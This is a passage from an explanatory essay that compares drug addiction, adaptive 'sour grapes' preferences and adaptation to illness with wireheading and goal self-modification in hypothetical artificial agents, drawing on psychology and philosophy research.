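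So the immediate alternative mattered more than how pleasant a rat's life was in general. Suppose heroin is worth 0.6 to a rat and an empty cage 0.2. With no other option, the rat takes the heroin. If it can have company worth 0.7, it chooses company, but if a delay reduces the value of company to 0.5, it goes back to heroin. The robot in the dusty house, by contrast, passed up a free move to a house worth 0.7 because its escape was worth 1. For most of these rats, a drug was evidently a much less perfect escape than a falsified reading is for a robot.

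A more interesting cage can also reduce drug use in rats that live alone. In *Environmental Enrichment Attenuates Fentanyl-Seeking Behavior and Protects against Stress-Induced Reinstatement*, Higginbotham, Dearman and colleagues (2026) kept rats alone and gave some of them a changing set of new objects. The objects didn't affect how the rats learned to take fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but rats with objects took less of it later. If boredom had drawn the rats to fentanyl, we might have expected the groups to differ from the start. Surroundings may also change how drugs work in the brain. According to *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition* (2021), amphetamine releases more dopamine in rats from enriched cages, yet these rats are less inclined to work for the drug, at least at low doses.

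For humans, the usual version of the idea is the self-medication hypothesis. The psychiatrist Edward Khantzian proposed in 1985 that people become dependent on drugs because the drugs relieve particular kinds of suffering. He thought that heroin users, for example, were often trying to calm rage and aggression. A 2018 review of population surveys by Sarah Turner and colleagues found that somewhat over a fifth of people with anxiety or mood disorders said they used alcohol or drugs to relieve their symptoms. Self-medication is therefore common, but most people with these disorders don't report it. It is also hard to tell from such surveys whether the disorder or the drug use came first, because heavy drug use can itself cause anxiety and depression.

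The psychiatrist Anna Lembke argued in 2012 that clinicians should abandon the self-medication hypothesis, partly because it encourages them to treat a patient's other psychiatric disorder and leave the addiction untreated. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress but doubt that distress is the main problem in addiction. If it were, relieving it would end the addiction. But people relapse months after withdrawal ends, and some reportedly relapse after happy events such as a promotion or a lottery win. Robinson and Berridge also cite a figure that under 4 percent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic drug use.

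Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate drug use from addiction. Robinson and Berridge say that distress or social pressure may fully explain why many people use drugs, and that these people may be able to stop when their lives improve. Most of the Vietnam veterans fit this description. Robinson and Berridge's own theory concerns the minority who keep wanting the drug after the reason for taking it has gone. A rival proposal, *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026), calls this theory useful but incomplete because it includes little about what normally restrains such wanting. Bad circumstances, and above all a lack of alternatives, seem to make drug use more likely, but they don't fully explain the addiction that sometimes follows.

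### Why most people decline heroin

Most people know that heroin can cause intense pleasure, and many could get some, but they don't want to. This would be strange if people simply sought the highest reward signal they knew of.

One explanation is that people judge a plan to take heroin by their current values, which is current-utility evaluation. They have learned through experience to care about things like their families and their work, and they expect addiction to damage these. Reading about heroin doesn't change those values, because the reader doesn't receive the drug's reward. Taking a dose does deliver the reward, and may weaken the values that would have rejected the plan and make a second dose look more attractive.

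This protection works only if people foresee the change. Suppose that, by a woman's present values, her life is worth 8, a life of addiction would be worth 2, and one evening on heroin would add 0.1. Robinson and Berridge put the share of people who become addicted after trying heroin at 25 to 40 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, her expected loss from trying it is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, far more than the 0.1 she would gain. But if she thinks the risk is only 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.06 and the evening looks worthwhile. She then resembles the ignorant chess program, which doesn't foresee the effects of a change of goal.

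Bad circumstances weaken the protection too. A man whose life is worth 3 by the same standard would lose only 1 to addiction. If he and the woman both believe the risk is 5 percent, she expects to lose 0.3 and declines, while he expects to lose 0.05 and tries the drug. He tries it because he has less to lose by the values he has today, not because he has counted how happy heroin would make him by his changed values. At the true risk of 30 percent, he would decline as well.

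Rats in Olds's experiments couldn't choose in advance to avoid the stimulation, because they didn't know what the pedal did until they had stepped on it. Patients who first receive an opioid in hospital may not have chosen the exposure either.

Another possible explanation relies more on evolution. A creature that learned only from its own rewards might eventually work out that the reward comes from a circuit in its head and start to care about the circuit. People may be reluctant to do this because they evolved to care about real children, friends and food, and not merely the signals these produce. In his essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Tomasik adds that if a drug is common enough in a species' environment, evolution will favour individuals that don't find it very rewarding. The two explanations are compatible, since evolution may have shaped what people start out caring about,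 while people judge particular plans by their current values.

### The experience machine

The experience machine in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a more complete escape. You would float in a tank while electrodes in your brain gave you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most of us wouldn't plug in, because we want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do.

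Tomasik imagines a version of the machine that would make people believe that they, their families and the whole world were perfectly happy. He argues that people would still refuse to enter, because they know that nobody would be looking after their children or contributing to society in their place. Once inside, they wouldn't be troubled by this, since they would believe all was well.

People do tend to decline when researchers ask them. When the philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) presented participants with an offer much like Nozick's, 84 percent turned it down. But this may partly reflect a preference for whatever life one already has. To test that, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay, compared with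 46 percent of those told nothing about their real lives and 50 percent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

If people cared only about being in touch with reality, nearly everyone should have left, including the prisoners, and if they cared only about comfort, many more of the artists should have left. The answers make more sense if people judge by how bad the alternative is and by their present attachments, which in this story are to friends and projects inside the machine. Still, the question is far-fetched, and students who say they would stay in the machine have not had to do it.

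The machine is an imperfect parallel to drug use. Like the delusion box, it gives people false evidence about the world. Heroin mostly leaves the evidence alone and changes how the person feels, so someone who takes it usually still knows that the rent is unpaid. This makes the drug closer to a faulty reward sensor than to a picture taped over a camera.

### What addiction changes

The first time someone takes a drug for pleasure or relief, the act looks much like wireheading. The drug raises their reward signal without improving their circumstances or changing what they care about.

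Repeated drug use can change what the user wants. Robinson and Berridge theorize that, in vulnerable people, a drug makes the dopamine system increasingly responsive to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change can last for years after the person stops. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which people who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high but didn't increase. The person chose to drink, but the stronger desire was a side effect rather than a goal they decided to adopt.

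Drug use can begin as wireheading and lead to self-modification that the user did not choose. A program that rewrites its goal to "return 1" is completely satisfied afterwards, whatever happens, but addiction gives people a goal that they have to work hard to meet again and again. Judged by that new goal, their circumstances are often worse than before, and an evening without the drug may seem worse than it once did.

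The old goals also remain. People with addictions often sincerely want to quit, just as the woman with the electrode wanted her family to take the stimulator away. Robinson and Berridge think such people can still choose, since they sometimes resist and they respond to incentives. In their view, such a compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it." Addiction seems to add a powerful competing desire rather than replace one set of values with another.

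A side effect of some Parkinson's drugs shows that medicine can change what people want even when they aren't seeking pleasure or escape. These drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 percent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, sometimes to the point of compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. The patients don't appear to enjoy these activities more than they used to. The compulsions typically decline when doctors reduce the dose or stop the treatment.

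Recovery from drug addiction can be slower. Detoxification removes the drug's effect on the signal, much as repairing the camera does for a blinded robot. This was more or less enough for most of the addicted soldiers who came back from Vietnam. But a person whose dopamine system has become sensitised may leave the clinic sober, without withdrawal symptoms and determined not to use again, and still crave the drug on meeting a former dealer a year later.

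## The fox and the grapes, or ceasing to want what is out of reach

Addiction can give people a desire they never decided to have. People can also lose a desire because they can't satisfy it. In one of Aesop's fables, a fox jumps at some grapes on a high vine, can't reach them, and walks away saying they were sour anyway. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference that has adjusted to what is available.

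The fox ends up content without getting any grapes, like a robot that stops caring about dirt. But the fable leaves open whether he has changed what he wants or only what he believes about the grapes.

### Elster's question for utilitarians

Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social scientist, used the fable against utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. In the title chapter of his book *Sour Grapes*, Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if circumstances shape those wants.

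Suppose a law bans foxes from the vineyard. A utilitarian who asks the fox what he wants will conclude that the ban does him no harm, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for the ban.

In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two objections. The first is that if people's wants adapted completely to whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them, so utilitarianism couldn't recommend one policy over another. The second is that even a fox who makes the best of things would have been better off with the grapes.

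### A false belief or a new taste

Holton also notes that the fable doesn't quite fit the idea it is supposed to illustrate. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, but he could have stopped wanting grapes without making any mistake.

Suppose the fox values a meal of sweet grapes at 10 and a meal of sour ones at 0, and is 90 percent sure that these are sweet. The meal is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to him. If his failure to reach the grapes convinces him that the chance is only 10 percent, the meal's value drops to 1. If he remains 90 percent sure but loses his taste for sweet grapes, so that a meal of them is worth only 1 to him, the value drops to 0.9. He walks off in both cases because the meal is now worth so little to him.

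We could tell the two foxes apart by giving each a ripe grape. The fox with the false belief would discover his mistake and want the rest of the bunch, while the fox with the new taste would notice that the grape was sweet and not care. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* makes a similar distinction formally. In one of its models, preferences change only because of new information, and the agent's fundamental desires stay fixed. In another, those desires can change too.

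So only the fox whose taste changed has modified his goals. The fox in the fable is closer to an agent that overwrites its own beliefs. He still has the same values, so accurate information about the grapes would bring back his desire for them, just as repairing the camera would bring back the robot's low score.

The difference also affects Elster's argument. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied when what a person wants is actually the case, whatever they know or feel. By this definition, the mistaken fox still has an unsatisfied desire for sweet fruit, so a utilitarian can count the ban as a loss to him. Elster's objection is much harder to answer if the fox has really lost his taste for grapes.

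### Drifting and planning

Elster doesn't think all adjustment to circumstances is bad. He contrasts the fox with someone who recognises the limits of her situation and deliberately trains herself to want things she can have, which he calls character planning. The fox makes no such decision, because a causal process changes his preferences "behind his back".

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, lists some further differences that Elster's book draws between unnoticed adaptation and planning. Unnoticed adaptation tends to go further than the situation requires, while planning can match a person's wants exactly to what is possible. Unnoticed adaptation usually works by lowering the value the person places on what is out of reach, whereas planning usually raises the value they place on what is available.

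Colburn argues that Elster never explains why one process should be worse than the other. His own answer is that adaptation involves *covert* influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox can't very well think "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't jump high enough", since how high he can jump has no bearing on how they taste. But someone who gives up the violin because she has no time to practise can state her reason and still stand by her decision. Colburn rejects the simpler explanation that adaptation is worse because it is unconscious, since hunger and tiredness also produce desires without a conscious decision and don't threaten anyone's autonomy.

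Planning has limits too, and Elster admits that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their own characters. Some states are hard to reach by aiming at them. Trying to fall asleep can keep a person awake, and a fox who kept telling himself not to want grapes would keep thinking about them.

### Preferences that people would endorse

Most people have adjusted their ambitions to their talents and to the jobs on offer, and it would be strange to call all of them irrational. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection, even if she has never reflected on it. A failed concert pianist who has come to love teaching meets this test if he would still endorse that love after thinking about how it arose. The fox in the fable would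 probably not endorse his dislike of the grapes on reflection.

Bruckner concedes that the test needs more work. People can reflect and still endorse irrational preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes a kind of adaptation that people might miss even when they reflect, in which they change the meaning of their own reasons. Suppose a woman wants a challenging job, fails to get one, and takes a dull one instead. If she now says she likes the dull job because staying awake is a challenge, she is using the same word for a different standard. She may believe that her values haven't changed.

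The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty or under another person's control often stop hoping for change and learn to take pleasure in small things, so a measure based on satisfaction makes their deprivation look mild. He cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were typically worse off. These answers are about health rather than desires, so some of the widows may have held a false belief, like the fox that wrongly believes the grapes are sour.

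The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who has worked with Sen, describes a woman called Jayamma who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for decades. Only men could move up to better-paid work, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as live in good health, as well as by whether they are satisfied.

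Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that suggests Bruckner's test might not catch such cases. A woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If we ask her to reflect, she may side with obedience, because her upbringing has shaped the standard she judges by. Similarly, a chess program that had switched its goal to "return 1" would use that goal to evaluate the switch, and so would rate it favorably. Reflection is a useful check only if the person can draw on some values that the deprivation hasn't altered.

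On the other hand, people can put up with deprivation without adapting to it. The philosopher Uma Narayan warned in 2002 against assuming that women who follow restrictive customs have come to want them. Many dislike parts of the custom and go along with it because they would lose too much by refusing. These women have neither a false belief nor a new goal, though an observer might not be able to tell.

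### The Stoic case for wanting less

The Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome, recommended deliberately wanting less. Epictetus begins his *Handbook* by separating things that are up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from things that aren't, such as our bodies, property and reputation. He thinks people whose happiness depends on things that aren't up to them will sooner or later be miserable, so he advises his readers to wish for events to happen as they do.

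Stoics held that virtue is the only true good. They called health and wealth "indifferent" because having them doesn't make a life good, but they thought it reasonable to prefer health to sickness and to take steps to stay well. So a Stoic who can't reach the grapes doesn't have to pretend they are sour. The Roman writer Cicero explains the Stoic position with the example of an archer who does everything he can to hit the target. The archer's real goal is to shoot well, which he can do even if a gust of wind makes him miss.

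For the Stoics, a desire rests on a judgement that something is good, so they would say they are correcting a mistake about what is worth wanting, not editing their goals to suit the world. Elster's chapter opens with a similar thought from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who writes that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it exposed the illusion in the desire instead of creating one about the grapes.

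Anyone who thinks that health is good for its own sake will find this less convincing. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared the strategy to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off and then training oneself to want nothing that requires a leg. Holton is more sympathetic, and thinks that someone who wants desires that fit the world, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, can pursue that aim perfectly rationally.

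### What people expect after they fail

Psychologists have tested whether people react like Aesop's fox. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, which they report in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020). In most of these, people did a practice round of a cognitive test and then received made-up results. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, half were told they were in the bottom 20 percent and half in the top 20 percent. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how happy they would feel if they reached the top 10 percent on the real test.

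People who thought they had done badly expected less happiness from a top score than the others did. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or how they would do in life. Then everyone received a top score, and both groups were equally happy. The main exceptions were people strongly motivated to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

Getting the top score is like the fox getting a ripe grape. If failure had removed people's desire to do well, success should not have pleased them much. It made them happy, which suggests that they still wanted to do well and had misjudged how success would feel, like the fox with the false belief. But the top score also brought success within reach, so their desire may have faded after the practice round and come back when they succeeded.

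The effect seems to depend on whether the test matters. In *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate things like the weight of a whale or the number of leaves in a picture. The first study presented the task as a fun quiz, and people expected more happiness from succeeding at a test they had just failed than at one they had just passed.

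In a second study with 407 people, the researchers told some that the test was fun and others that it measured intelligence and predicted success. They again made up the participants' test results.

| What people heard about the test | Expected happiness after a high score | Expected happiness after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| It measures intelligence | 9.50 | 8.42 |
| It is fun | 8.45 | 8.65 |

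Only the intelligence test produced a clear sour-grapes pattern. People with low scores expected about the same happiness from the intelligence test as from the fun quiz. The difference between the tests came mainly from people with high scores, who expected more from the intelligence test. Some of the effect may therefore be that success makes an important goal more appealing. People who failed the intelligence test may also have been playing down its importance, since otherwise they should have expected more happiness from it than from a fun quiz.

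People can adjust in this way without failing personally. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) found that people adjusted how desirable they considered future political outcomes, even though they weren't responsible for them.

### Do people devalue what they turn down?

In an older line of experiments, people put things out of their own reach by choosing something else. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) asked 225 women at the University of Minnesota to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an 8-point scale. Most of them then chose one of two products as payment, and Brehm packed up the one they picked. Afterward, the women rated all eight products again.

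When the women chose between two articles they had rated similarly and received no further information about them, their rating of the chosen article rose by 0.26 points on average and their rating of the rejected one fell by 0.66. These figures correct for the usual drift between a first and a second rating. Women who received an article as a gift didn't rate it any higher afterward.

Brehm attributed the changes to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Choosing the toaster conflicts with every good thought about the radio, so people reduce the discomfort by thinking less of the radio. Psychologists repeated this experiment in many forms over the next 50 years and kept finding the same effect.

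Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the method can produce the same result even if nobody's preferences change. A rating is a rough measure of what someone likes, and their later choice provides more information. The people who choose the toaster probably liked it slightly better all along, so their second rating of it tends to be higher.

People's ratings of a chosen and a rejected poster can move apart after the choice even if their tastes stay the same. Suppose everyone first rates two posters at 7, but half of them actually like poster A at 7.5 and poster B at 6.5, and the other half like them the other way round. People pick their real favourite 80 percent of the time, and their second ratings are accurate. When they pick their favourite, its rating rises by 0.5 and the other poster's falls by 0.5, so the chosen poster gains 1 point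 relative to the rejected one. When they pick the other poster, the chosen poster loses 1 point relative to the rejected one. The average gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points.

The same problem affects an experiment by Louisa Egan and colleagues with four-year-olds, who chose between stickers that they seemed to like equally. A child who had picked sticker A over B then chose between B and a third sticker, C. Children picked B only 37 percent of the time, which looks like sour grapes if we expect 50 percent. But a child who picked A over B probably already preferred A. That leaves three possible rankings, ABC, ACB and CAB, and B beats C in only one of them. So we should expect about 33 percent even if no child has changed their mind.

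Chen and Risen tested their objection by asking 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, even though the second group had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause the change. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second study, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, a difference that fell just short of significance.

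Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's theorem about the problem is incorrect as stated, but recovered part of it. The practical warning still holds, since Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found apparent preference change in simulated people whose true preferences never changed. When both items were attractive, most of the apparent change was a fall in the rejected item's rating, as in Brehm's experiment.

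Better experiments suggest that choosing does change preferences, but by less than psychologists had thought. Izuma and Murayama describe one in which people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two thousandths of a second. The screen had actually shown meaningless letters, so the choice couldn't reveal what they liked. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the places they thought they had picked. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and estimated the average effect at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected ones. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, estimated it at 0.40 from 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people.

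But cognitive dissonance may not be the right explanation. Another classic test of the theory asks people to act against their beliefs, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that a repeat with nearly 4,900 people raised doubts about the theory. We also can't tell from the ratings in free-choice experiments whether people's tastes have changed or only their opinions of the items they rated.

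### Choosing to stop wanting

The fox with the false belief doesn't compare possible futures, and neither does a fox whose taste fades unnoticed. If the belief or taste changes because the change feels better than frustration, the comfort that follows has shaped it without any calculation, much as a simple learner returns to the shower because the reading there was high. The result is similar to that of later-utility evaluation.

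A fox who plans could judge a change in what he wants by his later values or his present ones. If he used his later values, he would have as much reason to stop wanting food he can catch as food he can't, since a fox who wants nothing is never disappointed. If he uses his present values, he needs a better reason than avoiding disappointment to stop wanting food.

Suppose the fox values the grapes at 10 and a mouse at 1, and can catch one mouse an hour for ten hours a day. While he wants the grapes, he spends four of those hours jumping at them, so he catches only six mice. Let p be the chance each day that a branch sags enough for him to reach the grapes. If he goes on wanting them, his day is worth 6 + 10p on average. If he stops wanting them, he catches ten mice but won't notice the branch, so his day is worth 10. By his present values, he should stop wanting the grapes whenever p is below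 0.4.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals, because the theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that a goal matters only through the behaviour it leads to. A perfectly disciplined fox would still want the grapes, but would hunt mice and glance up at them now and then. Giving up the desire helps only if the desire itself takes up time or attention, as unsatisfied desires often do in people.

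Often the fundamental goal doesn't have to change. If the fox wanted the grapes only because he was hungry, hunting mice instead is a better plan for the same objective. Likewise, a student who fails to get into medical school and becomes a nurse may have wanted to look after sick people all along.

Sour grapes can distort even a careful decision of this kind. Scientific American notes that letting go of a goal is useful when it frees people to pursue better, more achievable ones, but that people who let go too early may miss something within reach. Suppose p is 0.5, so the fox should keep wanting the grapes, but his first failure makes him think they would bring him only half as much pleasure as they would. He now values them at 5, and wanting them seems worthwhile only if p is above 0.8. He gives them up and hunts mice, even though the grapes were worth waiting for, given how much he would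 have enjoyed them.

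## Adapting to illness and disability

The fox can catch mice instead of grapes, but some losses affect almost everything a person does. Someone whose kidneys fail may live with the consequences for decades. Psychologists have studied how people cope with losses like this, and whether they end up as unhappy as healthy people expect.

### Changing the world or changing oneself

A keen hill walker who develops arthritis in both knees can try to get back to the hills or try to care less about them. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (1982), Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder call attempts to bring the world into line with one's wishes *primary control*, and attempts to bring oneself into line with the world *secondary control*. They argue that people who seem passive have often just moved from primary to secondary control. They also think people usually mix the two, as when they compromise.

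Secondary control includes more than changing goals. The walker might lower her expectations by telling herself that her knees will never get better, which protects her from disappointment even if she wants to climb as much as ever. Or she might look for meaning in her illness that makes it easier to accept. Secondary control amounts to goal self-modification only when she stops wanting to climb the hills.

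Brandtstädter and Rothermund (2002), in *The Life-Course Dynamics of Goal Pursuit and Goal Adjustment*, draw a similar distinction that is more directly about goals. In the *assimilative* mode, people keep a goal and try to change their situation, as the walker does when she exercises her knees or buys walking poles. In the *accommodative* mode, their goals adjust to what they can still do, which Brandtstädter and Rothermund describe as dissolving a problem instead of solving it. If the walker comes to care less about summits and more about her garden, her arthritis is as bad as before, but it keeps her from less of what she wants.

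The chess program could change its goal by typing a command, but Brandtstädter and Rothermund argue that people cannot let go of a blocked goal simply by deciding to. If the walker resolves to forget about the hills, her preferences must already have begun to change, so her decision is a result of accommodation and not its cause. She can make letting go more likely, perhaps by moving to a flat part of the country, but that is a deliberate action and so belongs to the assimilative mode.

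People are also more selective than the hedonistic chess program, which would replace any goal with an easier one. According to Brandtstädter and Rothermund, accommodation begins when someone stops believing a goal is attainable, and it takes longer when the goal is important. As long as the walker thinks surgery might work, she will probably keep wanting to walk in the hills. She may even want it more for a while, because obstacles can make a goal more attractive.

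In one experiment, 78 psychology students solved anagrams on a screen while irrelevant words appeared around them. After some ordinary anagrams, one group received strings of letters that couldn't form any word. At first these students remembered fewer of the irrelevant words, presumably because they were concentrating harder. As they kept failing, they remembered more. Their attention had evidently become less focused, though that doesn't prove they had stopped wanting to solve the anagrams.

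Surveys provide more direct evidence about goals. People tended to rate a goal as less important the further they felt from reaching it, and this tendency was weaker or absent in people with more symptoms of depression. Brandtstädter and Rothermund conclude that being unable to let go of blocked goals helps to keep people depressed. Part of the pattern could arise because people probably make less progress towards goals they never cared much about. But changes in distance and importance over time were related in a similar way, which fits the idea that people downgrade goals they can't reach.

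### Denial, distraction and dulled pain

If the walker insists that her knees are improving when they aren't, she still wants to climb but is misreading the evidence, so her denial is closer to the delusion box than to a change of goal. Rothbaum and colleagues generally class denial as primary control, even though it improves nothing, because someone who denies a failure can go on believing that they will eventually change the world.

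The walker might also distract herself by filling her days with television so that she doesn't have to think about her knees. She would keep her goal and adopt no false belief, like a robot that shuts its eyes. Drinking to ease her frustration would act on how she feels, as drug use often does.

Brandtstädter and Rothermund count something like distraction as part of accommodation. They suggest that people who believe they can do nothing about a problem become more inclined to ignore signs of it. They cite an experiment in which people seemed less sensitive to cues preceding a painful stimulus when they could not escape it.

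Long exposure to uncontrollable pain can also make animals less sensitive to pain. The animals' own opioids seem to cause this, since a drug that blocks opioids removes the effect. Brandtstädter and Rothermund interpret the effect as neutralising a blocked intention, in this case the intention to escape. But an animal that feels less pain may dislike pain as much as before. It is getting a weaker signal about the same injury, which looks more like wireheading than like a new goal. What psychologists call accommodation can therefore involve both wireheading and self-modification.

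### How dialysis patients feel

Healthy people tend to think that serious illness is worse than patients say it is. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Patients might have overstated it, perhaps to avoid sounding like complainers, or healthy people might have underestimated how well patients adapt.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested these explanations by recording people's moods as they went about their lives. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure who relied on a machine to filter their blood three times a week, typically for about three hours. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random times, usually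 once in every 90 minutes of the day. At each beep, they rated how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy people 43 times.

Everyone also estimated their mood from memory and imagined how they would feel in other circumstances.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
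| Reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Expected on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Expected if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference between 0.70 and 0.83 was not statistically significant. Healthy people thought dialysis would make them feel bad on average, but the patients mostly felt fairly good. The patients also remembered their week accurately, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it had been.

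The patients' adaptation involved more than sour grapes. If they had simply talked themselves out of wanting health, they would have said that it wouldn't make them much happier. Instead, they thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people actually reported. They had adapted to losing their health but still overestimated how happy it would make them. Riis and colleagues suggest that they may have been imagining the joy of recovering, which would fade, instead of a life in which they had always been well.

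So the patients' good mood doesn't show that they had stopped valuing health. They may have changed other goals, which the study didn't measure, or their moods may have recovered without any change of goals. Some psychologists think people have a baseline mood, partly inherited, to which they return after good or bad events. This resembles Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness, by which an agent that gets what it expects is no longer unhappy, however poor its circumstances. A patient who has grown used to dialysis can feel normal and still have good reasons to want a new kidney.

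The study has no record of how the patients felt before they became ill, so it can't show that any individual returned to an earlier mood. Only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part, although those who declined gave a similar average rating, 0.74, on a short questionnaire. With 49 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 points or more.

### Disability over many years

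Researchers can compare people's lives before and after a disability by using surveys that interview the same people every year. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas published results from two such surveys, both nationally representative. One included 679 people who became disabled, with an average of about seven years of data before the disability and seven years after. The other included 272, with about three and a half years before and five after.

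Happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. These losses are moderate to large, since a fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom sixth.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also followed people over time and found considerably more recovery. They estimate that people eventually regain about 30 to 50 percent of the life satisfaction they lose when they become disabled, depending on how severe the disability is. They call their calculations illustrative, but they agree with Lucas that adaptation is incomplete.

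These results can be partly reconciled with the dialysis study, which could well have missed the smallest drop that Lucas found. The patients' average moods had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so that drop of 0.40 standard deviations would be about 0.2 points on the mood scale. The study would almost certainly have detected the largest drop, which would be about 0.6 points. This comparison is rough because satisfaction with life as a whole isn't the same as mood at a given moment, and long-term disabilities vary much more than kidney failure does.

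Healthy people are probably wrong to think that dialysis would make them miserable most of the time. But people don't adapt completely to everything, since many who become disabled still rate their lives lower years later.

### Letting go and starting again

Adaptation may depend partly on how easily people give up goals they can no longer reach, and on whether they find new ones. Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues measured these two tendencies separately in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003). They asked, for example, whether people usually find it easy to reduce their effort when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, and whether they start working on something else.

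In their first study, of 115 students, those who let go of goals more easily reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems. Those who took up new goals more readily reported the same, along with a stronger sense of purpose. Students who did neither were the most stressed and felt least in control of their lives.

The second study compared 62 young adults with 58 people aged 55 to 89. Among the young adults, new goals mattered mainly for people who had trouble letting go of old ones. Among the older people, those who let go easily but struggled to find new goals had particularly low emotional well-being. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that such people might be better off staying committed to an impossible goal than having nothing to pursue. Young adults who give up a goal may find it easier to believe that another will come along.

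The third study included 20 parents whose children were being treated for cancer and 25 parents of healthy children. Letting go meant giving up things like career plans and regular leisure activities, and the parents could still hope for their child's recovery. On a scale from 0 to 60, the parents of children with cancer had an average depression score of 18.65, compared with 7.24 for the others. Those who found it easier to let go and to adopt new goals had lower scores, and some scored close to the parents of healthy children. The two groups were about equally good at letting go, so the crisis hadn't made it any easier.

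All three studies measured everything at one time, so they can't establish that changing goals made anyone feel better. People who already feel well may find it easier to change goals. The same problem affects much of the later research. For example, *Giving up on unattainable goals* (2007) reports that people who gave up goals more easily had better self-reported health and a more normal daily rhythm of the stress hormone cortisol, whereas taking up new goals was unrelated to physical health.

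*A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment*, by Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, combines 235 studies found in searches up to May 2025. It reports each association as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Tendency | Correlation with distress | Correlation with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.12 | −0.03 (not significant) |
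| Taking up new goals | −0.21 | 0.26 |
| Being flexible about goals in general | −0.27 | 0.33 |

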